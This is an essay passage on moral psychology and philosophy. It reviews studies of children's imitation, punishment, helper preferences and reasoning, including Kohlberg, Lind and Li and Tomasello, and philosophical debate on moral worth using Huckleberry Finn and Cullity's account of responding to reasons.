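We might expect a child who understands the reasons for norms to copy people who behave well and ignore people who don't. Three-year-olds are selective about whom they copy. Oláh and Király (2019), in *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, showed 45 of them films of two young women. One ate with a fork and cut paper with scissors, while the other combed her hair with the fork and cut up a banana with the scissors. Each woman then built a tower of blocks, one using a double block for the middle and the other using two single blocks. Twelve children built theirs in some other way. Of the 33 who clearly followed one of the women, 26 followed the conventional one. It made no difference whether the women greeted the child and looked at him as a teacher might.

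The unconventional woman's methods worked, since a fork can comb hair and scissors can cut bananas, and she was as confident as the other woman. Oláh and Király think that children prefer to learn from people who know the customs of the children's own community. This preference is useful to a child, but it would be equally useful whether those customs were good or bad.

Kindness seems to influence children's copying much less. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested this on 89 children aged about five and a half. In two of the three groups, each child sat colouring with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new one. Then either the offender or the helper took a marble out of a transparent box using four useless actions, such as clapping and pushing a lever, before the one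 that worked. The child then took a turn alone in the room. Children copied an average of 2.1 useless actions from the helper and 1.6 from the offender, a difference that could easily be chance. The third group, which saw no demonstration, averaged 0.6, mainly because half of them pushed the lever anyway.

The other adult then showed the child the quick way, and copying dropped in both groups. Children who had learned the useless actions from the helper still performed them significantly more than the comparison group did, but those who had learned them from the offender did not. Schleihauf and Hoehl suggest that children first copy without thinking and consider the model's character only once they know there is a choice. But when the helper and offender groups were compared directly, they did not differ significantly (the averages were 1.2 and 1.0). One group can differ significantly from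 a baseline while the other falls just short, even if the groups hardly differ from each other, so these results are weak evidence that the children cared who had torn up the picture.

Children who copied the offender may still have minded what she had done. An adult who tears up pictures may know how to open a box, so it is sensible to learn from her. A better test would be to ask children to copy something that is itself wrong.

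### When the wrong doll is punished

Kenward and Östh (2012), in *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, came close to that test with 32 children in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Two experimenters acted out stories in which one child doll insulted and attacked another without provocation. An adult doll that had seen everything then announced a punishment of no sweets and no television. It punished the attacker in half of the stories and the victim in the other half. The experimenters then retold the story up to the attack, had the child play the adult doll, and said that what happened next could be the same as before or something new.

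After seeing the attacker punished, the children punished or told off the attacker in 34% of the retellings and never the victim. After seeing the victim punished, they punished or told off the attacker in 22% and the victim in 14%. In 48% of those retellings, the adult doll did nothing. The four-year-olds therefore did not reliably put the injustice right. Most of the time they punished nobody, and half of them never punished or told off anyone in any story. But when they did act, they chose the attacker more often than the victim, even straight after an adult had shown them the opposite. This is surprising, given how persistently children of this age copy useless taps and turns. The demonstration still had some effect, since seven of the 32 children punished the victim at least once after seeing it done, and none did so otherwise.

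Kenward and Östh think the children acted at least partly on a belief that antisocial actions deserve punishment. A child who believes this understands something about why the attacker, rather than the victim, should be punished. But four-year-olds have often seen adults tell off whoever did the hitting, at home and at nursery, and the children may have followed that familiar pattern instead of the odd one they had just watched. The adult doll also asked the victim, "Why are you fighting?", although the victim wasn't fighting. Some children may simply have been correcting the adult's factual mistake, as they might if the story had called a cow a horse.

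To try to find out what the children thought of the punisher, Kenward and Östh also let them choose which of two adult dolls to play. They expected the children to prefer the punisher when the punishment was deserved, but the children tended to avoid that doll whether it had punished the attacker or the victim. When the experimenters asked a few of them why they had chosen a doll, some gave reasons such as "because it's red".

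### Helpers and hinderers

All this assumes that children start by copying and may later come to judge conduct. Some psychologists think that children judge it from the start. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a wooden block with eyes that was struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, the infants preferred the helper. Hamlin and her colleagues later reported similar preferences with other scenes, and in infants of three months, who looked longer at the helper. A child of three months can hardly have learned this preference by copying others. Hamlin argued that morality has an innate core.

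Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents* (Vaporova and Zmyj, 2020) reviews the attempts. Scarf and colleagues noticed that in the original hill scene the climber bounced at the top after being helped but never after being hindered. When they varied the bouncing, infants' choices followed the bouncing rather than the helping. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version pointed in an odd direction, which could have hidden its goal from the infants. A later analysis that pooled many experiments found an overall preference for helpers, but it also found signs that journals had published mainly positive results and that the result depended on which research group ran the experiment.

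Vaporova and Zmyj then tried one of Hamlin's other scenes, in which a puppet struggles to open a box while another puppet either helps it or slams the lid. They showed it on video to infants of 9 and 14 months. Only 23 of 52 infants chose the helper, although the paper's list of exclusions implies that there were 49 infants, so the count may be slightly off. The infants clearly preferred the puppet on their right, which 36 of them chose. They were also no more likely to imitate the helper when it later played with a mitten. Four-year-olds showed no preference for the helper either. The children in Uppsala did pay attention to which doll had attacked, so choosing a puppet may be a poor measure of what a child thinks of its conduct.

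The largest test so far is ManyBabies 4, in which laboratories on five continents followed the same procedure for the hill scene. Lucca and colleagues (2025) reported the result in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. The 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. When the climber was a character with a goal, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. When an inanimate object took the climber's place, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

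That counts heavily against the original finding, at least for the hill. It doesn't rule out a very small preference, or one that appears later or in other scenes. Kenward and Östh describe an experiment by Hamlin and colleagues in which children of about 20 months had to take a treat from one of two puppets to give it to another. They tended to take it from the puppet that had behaved badly. By that age, a child has spent well over a year watching how people treat each other, so the choice is much weaker evidence of what the child was born with.

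Even a reliable preference in young infants would have several possible explanations. Kudrnova and colleagues report other researchers' suggestions that infants judge helpers to be morally good, that they like to deal with those who adopt other people's goals, or that they are interested in anyone who makes something new happen. An infant who reaches for the helper may simply like it, without thinking that everyone ought to help, whereas a three-year-old does seem to think there is a way everyone ought to dax.

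### A norm without its reason

When a three-year-old objects to the puppet, he treats what he copied as a standard for everybody, which is most of what Hart meant by accepting a rule. This goes beyond mimicry, which doesn't involve objecting when others act differently. But he can't be following the norm for its reason, because it has none. The useless action doesn't help ring the bell or benefit anybody, and the adult did it only because the experiment required it.

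So a child's protest, like Ines's scolding of her nephew, is poor evidence that he understands the reason for a norm, even when the norm has one. A boy who tells his brother to say sorry may only think that "sorry" comes after pushing, just as the useless action comes before the bell.

Some evidence suggests that children treat moral norms differently from the rules of daxing. Kenward and Östh cite earlier work in which children from about the age of three distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention and considered a person's intentions as well as the outcome. A child who makes these distinctions is responding to some of the facts that explain why moral norms matter. But he could have learned part of this from adults too, who are usually angrier about hitting than about bad table manners, and more forgiving of accidents than of deliberate harm.

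A small change to the doll stories could separate these possibilities. Suppose one doll knocks another over to get it out of the way of a falling shelf, and the adult doll takes away the rescuer's sweets. A child who has only learned that pushing gets people into trouble should retell the story as he saw it, while a child who knows what is wrong with pushing should let the rescuer keep the sweets in his version, even if all he can say is that the shelf was falling.

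## When children start to give reasons, and what it changes

A child who lets the rescuer doll keep its sweets shows some moral understanding without explaining anything. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists would have missed this because they measured moral development by what children said. Vaish and Tomasello point out in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality* that Jean Piaget, whose 1932 book founded the modern study of moral development, looked only at judgments that children could put into words. Lawrence Kohlberg, who extended Piaget's work, also asked children to state and explain their judgments.

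### Kohlberg's interviews

Kohlberg began by presenting moral dilemmas to 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, reprints the most famous one. Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can borrow only half of that, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have stolen it, but scored only the reasons they gave.

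One child says that Heinz was wrong to steal the drug because he will be punished. Another, in an example from Crain, says that Heinz can take it, since he tried asking for it and the theft is too small for anyone to punish. Kohlberg put both answers at stage 1, the lowest of his six stages, because both children judge the theft by whether the authorities would punish it.

People who agree about Heinz can also be at different stages. A young child may say that stealing is against the law, but when pressed can add only that thieves go to jail. An older person may condemn the theft because society would fall apart if everybody broke the law whenever they had a good reason. Kohlberg put the first answer at stage 1 and the second at stage 4. People at stage 2 appeal to self-interest and bargains, those at stage 3 to good motives, and those at stages 5 and 6 to rights and principles that any society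 should respect. Kohlberg later stopped scoring stage 6, partly because he couldn't find people who reasoned that way consistently.

He had good reason to ignore the yes or no, since it is one bit of information and, like a returned wallet, could have many causes. But his method assumes that people show competence by justifying their answers, so we can't use it to test whether competence requires justification. Tom, who can say only "That's what you do", would score badly however many wallets he returned, and nobody could tell from the interview that the score was unfair to him.

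### Rating the other side's arguments

The German psychologist Georg Lind devised a test that doesn't depend on eloquence. In his Moral Competence Test, people read about somebody who has made a hard decision and judge whether it was right. They then read arguments for and against it, which vary in quality by Kohlberg's stages, and rate how acceptable each one is. Lind wanted to know whether people rate an argument by its quality or by the side it supports.

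A simplified version has four arguments, a good one and a poor one on each side. Anna, who agrees with the decision, rates both supporting arguments +3 and both opposing arguments −3. The score is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that the quality of the arguments accounts for, so Anna scores 0. Clara also agrees with the decision, but she rates the good argument on each side +3 and the poor one −3, so she scores 100. Ben rates the supporting arguments +4 and +2, and the opposing ones −2 and −4. He only slightly prefers the better argument on each side, so he scores 10. Lind describes low scorers as using arguments to defend a decision they have already made (rationalisation), and high scorers as using them to examine it (rationality), which most people find hard.

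The test requires a person only to recognise a good reason, the least demanding ability that "able to give reasons" might mean. But they must do so when the reason counts against their own view, which is when recognition is most difficult. Someone who gave the poor arguments +3 and the good ones −3 would also score 100, because the calculation measures how consistently quality affects the ratings, but not in which direction. A high score therefore means little without checking which arguments the person preferred.

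### What preschoolers know and say

Kohlberg's youngest subjects seemed to think that an act is wrong because somebody will punish it. Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and others doubted this, and they asked preschoolers easier questions, such as how bad it is to hit someone, whether the child who did it should get into trouble, and whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it. *The Reasons Young Children Give to Peers When Explaining Their Judgments* (Mammen and Köymen, 2017) summarises this research. Children of three and four judge moral offences, such as stealing, to be worse and more deserving of punishment than breaches of convention, such as eating with one's hands. In Smetana's interviews, preschoolers also tended to say that moral offences would be wrong even without a rule, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they think wrongness comes from authority.

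Children also apply the two kinds of norm to different people. In a 2012 experiment that Mammen and Köymen describe, three-year-olds protested when anyone destroyed another person's property, but they protested about someone playing a game wrongly only if the player belonged to their own group.

None of this requires a child to explain why stealing is wrong. Mammen and Köymen, with Michael Tomasello, analysed 72 pairs of German nursery children, half aged three and half aged five, to find out what children say when they have to convince somebody. One child in each pair heard a story in which, for example, a girl called Mia puts a toy car in a box. In some versions, Mia was stealing another child's car. In others, she put a yellow car in the green box, although her nursery's rule was to put it in the yellow one. The partner heard about a character who did nothing wrong. The pair then had to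 agree which character should go without a marble, so the child who knew about the offence had to explain it.

Five-year-olds gave a reason in 60% of the rounds and three-year-olds in 33%. Nearly half of the younger children's reasons were irrelevant, for example that the colour of a character's dress matched the marble. When the offence broke a local rule, 29 of the 41 relevant reasons stated the rule, for instance that yellow toys must go in the yellow box. When the offence was moral, only two of the 37 relevant reasons stated a rule, and the other 35 just said what the offender had done, as in "She stole."

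The children had heard the relevant rule in both versions, so they knew it even when they left it out. The researchers think the children assumed their partner knew stealing was wrong. A milder offence might need more explanation even if the rule were equally familiar, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a short answer can be a poor guide to what the speaker understands. Tom's first reply may have been short because he thought the rest was obvious, though that doesn't explain why he had nothing to add when his friend pressed him. A child who says "She stole" may also be only repeating the experimenter's word, and nobody in the study asked what was wrong with stealing.

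Children can weigh reasons before they can state them well. Li, Tucker and Tomasello (2022) introduced 64 young children to puppets that promised to show them a toy and then didn't. Some puppets gave an unselfish excuse, some gave a selfish one and others gave none. The children judged the puppets with unselfish excuses less harshly. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that both three- and five-year-olds did this, but that only the five-year-olds explained their verdicts differently depending on the excuse. A three-year-old may recognise a good reason without being able to say what makes it good. The excuses had no detectable effect on whether children of either age told on a puppet, liked it or wanted to invite it.

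### A hedgehog that asks why

Kohlberg believed that children advance when others challenge their views and they have to think of better ones, not when adults teach them the next stage. This is a version of the developmental claim that practice in giving reasons builds competence. In *Disagreement, justification, and equitable moral judgments*, Li and Tomasello (2022) observe that earlier studies had only correlated children's conversations with their moral development and disagreed about which kinds of conversation mattered. They therefore ran an experiment over Zoom with 129 children aged 4 to 5½.

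Children of this age tend to want everyone to get the same, whatever the circumstances. The experimenter told each child six stories about dividing playtime or tidying up. In one, a boy had already cleaned four tables and another boy only one, and the child had to say whether either should do more of the remaining work, and if so which. A hedgehog puppet then agreed or disagreed with the child, and either asked why or didn't, depending on the child's randomly assigned group. After the puppet left, the child judged six new stories about sharing biscuits and punishing misbehaviour. This time the experimenter asked every child for reasons.

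In both sets, four of the six stories called for an unequal division. The table shows the percentage of answers in which children chose the unequal division. The first column leaves out the opening story, which children answered before Hedgy had reacted to anything.

| What the puppet did | With the puppet | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and asked nothing | 19% | 24% |
| Agreed and asked why | 47% | 36% |
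| Disagreed and asked nothing | 41% | 45% |
| Disagreed and asked why | 42% | 34% |

Asking children "Why?" more than doubled the proportion of such answers, although Hedgy had agreed with them and gave no hint that another answer was better. The question came after each decision, so it can only have affected later ones. Perhaps children who expected to have to explain themselves looked for a division they could defend. That would fit one of the researchers' suggestions, that pressure to justify a choice also pushes people to make one they can justify.

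But it is unclear whether the benefit lasted even until the end of a half-hour session. In the later stories, the difference between 36% and 24% was small enough to be due to chance. Li and Tomasello suggest that asking everyone for reasons at that point may have hidden a lasting effect. If so, the children who had never had to explain themselves should have improved once the experimenter began asking them for reasons, but they barely did. This may be because the later stories were harder. In the dissertation version of the study, *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, Li (2022) reports that fewer than a fifth of the children in any group gave the expected answer to a story about a girl who threw away her brother's lunch by mistake.

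Disagreement did have an effect that carried over, and it appeared quickly. Most children divided the first toy equally. Li found that 57% of these children chose the unequal division in the second story if Hedgy had simply disagreed with them, compared with 8% if Hedgy had simply agreed. The researchers attribute this to children realizing, when someone disagrees, that there may be something they haven't considered. But whenever Hedgy disagreed with a child who proposed equal shares in a story that called for unequal ones, it also proposed giving more to the right recipient. The children may have learned from that suggestion, as they would from any demonstration. A study in which the puppet said only "I don't think so" would help to settle whether disagreement alone has this effect.

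Children who chose the expected division were also more likely to give a good reason, but the correlation was only about 0.35 in both parts of the study, so children often did one without the other. A child could choose the right recipient and explain it badly, or choose equal shares and defend them well, for example by saying that if one girl got more biscuits the other would get fewer. Kohlberg would have scored the second child on her reasoning, regardless of her choice.

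All of these choices concerned imaginary children, and the child making them had nothing to lose. Li warned that the effect might not extend to other areas of morality, such as social exclusion, honesty and generosity (Medical Xpress, 2022). To learn whether asking children for reasons improves their conduct, researchers would have to watch them divide their own biscuits, preferably a week after asking.

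### Parents who explain

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman used the word "induction" for discipline that points out what the child's behaviour has done to somebody else, as when a mother says, "She's crying because you took her spade." He contrasted it with orders, threats and shows of coldness. In his view, induction makes the child feel for the victim and see himself as the cause, and the resulting guilt can later restrain him when no adult is there. Over time the child forgets who gave him the reason and treats it as his own.

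Most of the evidence for this is correlational. Li and Tomasello cite research on families in which talk about moral concerns and other people's feelings predicted how committed children were to moral standards. But parents may explain more to a child who listens and shout at one who doesn't. Parents who explain may also be gentler in other ways.

Experiments avoid that problem, though they are much less like family life. In the 1960s, Ross Parke forbade young boys to touch some attractive toys, and a loud noise sounded when they touched one. Boys who had also heard a reason, such as that the toys might break, touched them less when left alone. This is evidence about conduct as well as judgment. It shows that hearing a reason can help a child keep to a rule for a short time, but not that it makes him more considerate. The boys also did not have to give any reasons themselves.

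Children also accept poor reasons. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, told seven-year-olds about unfamiliar actions that seemed to harm nobody. The children became more likely to call an action wrong after hearing adults express disgust or anger about it. A parent's explanation may therefore instil a mistaken rule as effectively as a sound one.

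### Good reasoners and good conduct

If moral competence consists largely in reasoning, people who reason better should behave better. Augusto Blasi reviewed the research in 1980 and found that they generally do, though the evidence was clearer for delinquency than for honesty and altruism. He found little support for the idea that people at Kohlberg's highest stages resist social pressure better than others when they have to act.

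Later meta-analyses are similarly mixed. In 2006, Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies and found that young delinquents scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower on moral reasoning than other young people. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen non-delinquent would outscore a randomly chosen delinquent about 70% of the time. But delinquents may have had less schooling, which could affect how well they discuss the Heinz dilemma. And among people who have already offended, moral development only weakly predicts who will reoffend. In 2011, Eveline van Vugt and colleagues pooled 19 studies and found a correlation of about 0.11 between moral development and not reoffending, so moral development accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in reoffending.

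These are correlations, so even the stronger ones don't establish that better reasoning causes better behaviour. That may not matter for the evidential claim, since reasoning can be evidence of good behaviour without causing it. But the correlations are too weak to be of much use to the care home deciding whom to hire.

A weak correlation between moral reasoning and behaviour could arise in two ways. Some people may reason well about Heinz and still steal, because they don't care enough or because reasoning about a druggist in a story is easier than resisting temptation. Others may behave well but score badly because they can't explain themselves. An interview that scores only what people say would give them the same low mark as people who have never thought about anyone else. Supporters of Lind's test say its scores predict behaviour well, which would make sense if recognising a good argument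 matters more than producing one.

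## Acting well for reasons one cannot state

Philosophers who deny that moral competence requires giving reasons focus mainly on good people who can't explain their conduct, and their usual example is Huckleberry Finn.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has run away from his violent father and is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everybody Huck knows thinks that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and Huck has never doubted it. He looks for an excuse to keep quiet, finds none, and paddles off to turn Jim in. On the way he meets two men hunting for runaways, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck can't get the words out, and tells them the man is white. He then keeps them from looking by leading them to think his father is on board with smallpox. Afterwards he feels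 he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

Jonathan Bennett, who introduced the episode to philosophers in 1974, saw it as a conflict between morality and sympathy, which sympathy won. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argues instead that Huck acts for a moral reason, although he doesn't believe, even at the back of his mind, that he is doing right. In her account, living and talking with Jim has given Huck many small impressions that Jim is a person just like himself. He never thinks these over, but they change how he treats Jim, and at one point he is surprised to find himself apologising. When he gets the chance to betray Jim, he is reluctant largely because Jim is a person, which is also why betraying him would be wrong.

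Arpaly concludes that a person deserves moral praise for a right action if she did it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not she knows they are moral reasons. Arpaly defends the same view in her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) proposes a similar principle, that an action has moral worth when the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify the action. They don't coincide for Kant's merchant, because he charges fair prices for the sake of profit, while fair prices are right for the customers' sake. They do coincide for Marta, if we take her at her word, and for Huck, if Arpaly has read him correctly. Neither principle requires the agent to be able to state her reasons.

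Markovits found that her principle has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. For example, if returning the wallet is right only because it produces the most happiness, then Marta, who thought only of the owner, did not act for the reason that made it right. Markovits counts this against utilitarianism, but a utilitarian could instead see it as a flaw in her principle.

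Arpaly argues that the merchant who charges fair prices for profit would deserve no credit even if the profit motive were reliable. She imagines a world where an invisible hand ensures that pursuing profit always leads to fair prices. The merchant's honesty would then be perfectly reliable, but it would still be an accident that he did right, just as it is an accident that someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel.

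She also thinks people deserve more credit the more deeply they care. Joseph Goebbels complained in his diaries of attacks of compassion for the Nazis' victims, which he regarded as weakness and overcame fairly easily. Suppose that one evening he was too tired to resist and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, he would deserve hardly any credit, since his compassion prevailed only because he was exhausted. Huck's concern for Jim was strong enough to override what he had been taught all his life.

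However, moral worth belongs to single actions, whereas competence is a lasting capacity. Markovits imagines a fanatical dog-lover who saves a drowning stranger but would have ignored the man if his dog had been there. She thinks the rescue has moral worth, but nobody would call the rescuer morally competent because of it. Similarly, the credit Huck deserves for saving Jim isn't enough to show that he is morally competent.

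Arpaly's idea of deep concern is more useful here, because people who care deeply notice more and are harder to deter. But Arpaly grants that Huck lacks something important. Someone who mistakes his virtues for vices is likely to try to make himself worse. And some right actions, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard for a person who can't think well about moral questions. Huck is therefore fairly competent when dealing with a friend, but he might not be when voting.

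Huck is also a more extreme case than Tom. If somebody had told him he was right to protect Jim because Jim was as much a person as anyone, he would presumably have replied that this didn't excuse stealing. So he might fail even the easiest test, which is to recognise a good reason when somebody else offers it. But he would fail because he holds a false moral belief, not because he lacks words. Tom has no such belief about wallets, so someone who thinks Huck falls short of full competence need not think the same of Tom.

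### Was Huck only lucky?

*Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023) describes two main camps in the debate about moral worth. One, which includes Arpaly and Markovits, gives credit to people who respond to the features that make an action right. The other gives credit only to people who do the action because it is right. Sliwa (2016), in the second camp, argues that the agent must both care about doing right and know that her action is right. Huck's action fails this test if he believed that he was doing wrong.

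The second camp worries mainly that sympathy led Huck to the right action by luck. The same sympathy might lead a nurse to give a diabetic patient the cake he is begging for. Barbara Herman, in a passage Arpaly quotes, says a moral motive should give the agent an interest in the rightness of his action, so that it is no accident when he does right.

Arpaly replies that people who want to do right can also succeed by accident. She imagines Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing people is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. Ron would very much like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He acts rightly but deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why he shouldn't kill her. This is a good objection to anyone who requires only a desire to do right. It doesn't refute Sliwa, who also requires knowledge,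 because Ron's belief about Tamara rests on a falsehood and so probably isn't knowledge.

A better reply is that the charge of luck applies to Bennett's Huck but not to Arpaly's. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if he had helped Jim out of something like our fondness for animals with big eyes. But a person who responds to what makes an action right usually won't do it when that feature is absent. A nurse who cares about her patient's good, and isn't moved only by his pleading, won't give him the cake. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, then remembers their journey together and tears it up. Jim isn't there at the time, so Huck isn't just reacting to the sight of a frightened man.

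The philosopher Zoë Johnson King has a more general argument, which Holton sets out in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*. She holds that people do something by accident if they have no idea that they are doing it. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing, so he does it by accident. Since people deserve no credit for what they do by accident, Huck deserves no credit for doing the right thing.

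Holton thinks that her first premise is too strong. To turn a bicycle without skidding, a rider has to lean into the turn, and riders normally start leaning by briefly turning the handlebars in the opposite direction. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but they do it whenever they need to, so it isn't an accident. Similarly, a four-year-old who says "we went" doesn't know that she is using an irregular past tense, yet she doesn't get it right by chance. Holton doubts that Huck is much like a cyclist, though. Cyclists don't notice the movement because it happens too fast, whereas Huck notices that he is protecting Jim and worries about it. But this difference may help Huck. He protects Jim on purpose, and if he does so because Jim is a person, it isn't obvious why he must also classify the action as right before it can count in his favour.

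### What Twain thought

Holton objects instead that Huck wasn't as sure he was doing wrong as philosophers have assumed. Twain revised this episode for the readings he gave on a world tour in the 1890s. In the revised version, Huck says of his trip to betray Jim, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." So he doesn't act against his moral judgment, because by then he has none. Huck also complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week whether or not he had betrayed Jim. Holton infers that Huck already saw something moral in his loyalty to Jim, since otherwise his conscience could not have blamed him for giving Jim up.

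Holton uses the term "moral blindsight" for acting for a moral reason without any awareness of doing so. He takes it from blindsight, a condition in which people can respond to things they are apparently unaware of seeing. He expects moral blindsight to be rare, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible. People like to think well of themselves, so someone with a good motive will probably notice it. Sympathy also tends to produce moral beliefs, much as seeing a chair makes us believe there is a chair.

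Holton also finds no moral blindsight in another favourite example, Oskar Schindler. In an earlier paper, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had cited Schindler as Steven Spielberg's film portrays him, a cynical businessman who saves his Jewish workers and attributes this to weakness. But according to Thomas Keneally's carefully researched book, on which Spielberg based the film, the Nazis' treatment of Jews already disgusted Schindler in December 1939. Holton concludes that Schindler knew what he was doing and why.

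*Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?*, a 2007 commentary on Arpaly's book, argues that she mistakes an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles for unreflective responsiveness. Huck believes in loyalty to friends, a principle that favours Jim, and he had promised Jim not to tell, but he sometimes thinks that property matters more.

If these critics are right, Huck is a poor example of someone who acts well without knowing it. But one can still argue against requiring people to give reasons by pointing to someone who sees that an action is right or wrong and can't say why. Holton quotes an example from Twain's childhood in Missouri. When Twain was ten, he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at an enslaved man for doing something awkwardly, and the injured man died within the hour. Twain thought that the owner had a right to kill him, but he also thought the killing "somehow wrong"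 and was "not deep enough to explain" why. He wrote this some fifty years later and may have embellished the memory, but many people can recall similar moments from childhood.

### Detecting a reason and describing it

The title of Cullity's essay *Stupid Goodness* comes from *Paradise Lost*, in which Satan sees Eve and is so struck by her innocence that he briefly forgets his evil intentions. Milton calls him "stupidly good", meaning stunned. Satan admires Eve for qualities that really are admirable, so he is responding to reasons, though he can't speak. Cullity argues that ordinary people are often in a similar state.

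Cullity's starkest example is expressive aphasia, a condition that damages the ability to produce speech. A woman with aphasia may understand instructions and follow them for reasons she sees but cannot describe. Cullity takes this to show that detecting a reason and describing it are different skills.

How strongly aphasia counts against the constitutive claim depends on its form. Some people with aphasia can still compose a sentence in their heads but can't say it aloud. Cullity would say that they have kept the competence to give reasons and lost only the opportunity to use it, as if someone had gagged them, so a defender of the constitutive claim could still count them as able to give reasons. Severe forms, in which a person loses the competence too, are a harder problem for that claim. If a kind woman has a stroke and can no longer put a reason into words even silently, but still moves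 her chair so that a visitor can sit out of the draught, few people would say that she has become less morally competent. Her case doesn't refute the developmental claim, though, because she could talk for most of her life, and practice in giving reasons may have helped to make her considerate.

Cullity identifies four kinds of everyday case in which people respond to reasons better than they can describe them. One is recognition. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. Similarly, a child who has learned that it was wrong to smash his sister's model aeroplane may see that it would be wrong to tear up her drawing, before he has a word for what the two acts have in common.

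An art dealer may have a hunch that a painting is a forgery without being able to say why. A tactful guest may know which remark will rescue an awkward dinner but not why it works. People acting on such hunches may still be able to offer a reason, such as "it felt unsafe" or "I thought it would spare her embarrassment". Cullity accepts that this is a reason but says it isn't the only one. A feeling that a building is unsafe is reliable only because the person is picking up signs that it is about to collapse. Those signs are also reasons to leave, even though she can't name them.

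The third kind concerns how the parts of a whole fit together. J. M. W. Turner scratched and scrubbed at his wet paint in what looked like a frenzy until a ship appeared in perfect detail. He had a reason for each change, since it helped produce the finished picture, but he was famously bad at explaining his work. Cullity thinks that people often choose between a career and a friendship similarly, by sensing what would best continue the life they already have. Parents also do this for their children, as when a mother sees that one more term at a certain school would be wrong for her son but can't say what it would spoil.

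Love and admiration are the last examples. People don't usually decide to love someone by listing his merits, but they may still love him for his lovable qualities. Admiring someone's courage or generosity is a moral example, as is Satan's reaction to Eve.

Some of the four kinds count more than others against the requirement. The guest's hunch about what will embarrass someone is about how to help her, and the guest can still say why helping is good. The child with the drawing is a better counterexample because he can't name what makes the act wrong.

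### What it takes to respond to a reason

Critics object that in many of these cases people merely react to something that is in fact a reason, without treating it as one. A thermostat, for instance, switches on the heating when a room gets cold, and the cold is a reason to heat the room, but the thermostat doesn't treat it as a reason for anything. Cullity answers with an account of what responding to a reason requires. Slightly simplified, it has three conditions:

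1. The agent is sensitive, directly or indirectly, to the fact that gives her the reason.
2. Because of this sensitivity, it seems to her that there is a reason to respond in a certain way.
3. These two states cause her response in the right way, which means that they dispose her to adjust what she does so that it remains a response of that kind.

The first condition requires her to have a real connection with the fact, though she needn't put it to herself in words. Suppose a friend tells you as a joke that your house is on fire, and you rush home to find that it is. Your belief was true, but the fire itself had no influence on you, so you weren't responding to it.

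The second condition excludes the thermostat. It also excludes a would-be murderer in one of Cullity's examples, who sees that you are ill, takes the opportunity to try to poison you, and mistakenly gives you a drug that saves your life. Your illness was a reason to help you and it prompted him to act, but he didn't see it as a reason to help. A person can meet this condition without believing that she has a reason. Huck might sincerely deny that he has any reason to help Jim, while Jim's situation still seems to him to call for help, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

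The third condition excludes several kinds of accident. A nephew who is driving sees an assassin threatening his uncle and recognises a reason to save his uncle. The thought makes him shake so badly that he loses control of the car and runs the assassin over. He had the right reason in mind, but he would have swerved the same way if the assassin had been standing somewhere else. Cullity also excludes cases in which somebody else manipulates the agent into the right response, or the agent has switched reasons. In an example of switching, a husband remembers his wedding anniversary and sees a reason to pick up the phone and ring his wife, but then he starts thinking about the marriage and picks up the phone to ring a divorce lawyer.

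Tom, who took the wallet back and could say only, "That's what you do," meets the first condition, sensitivity to the owner's need, if, for example, he hurried because he noticed a bus pass and a prescription in the wallet. His answer suggests that he also meets the second, since returning the wallet seemed to him the thing to do. To find out whether it seemed so because of the owner's need or only because of a convention, we would have to change the facts. If he found a split, empty wallet in a litter bin and went looking for its owner, that would suggest he was following the convention, since nobody needs such a wallet back. Returning a hearing aid he found on the seat would suggest that he was responding to need, because its owner would need it badly and Tom may never have heard of a convention about hearing aids.

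For the third condition, suppose nobody answers the door and the house looks empty. A man who takes wallets to the address inside merely out of habit might push this one through the letterbox and go home. If Tom is responding to the owner's need, he will ask a neighbour where she has gone.

Tom can pass all these tests without saying anything about reasons. If he does, he responds to the same reason Marta does, and she is only better at describing it. If he fails them, teaching him to say "the owner will need it" won't make him more responsive to the owner's need.

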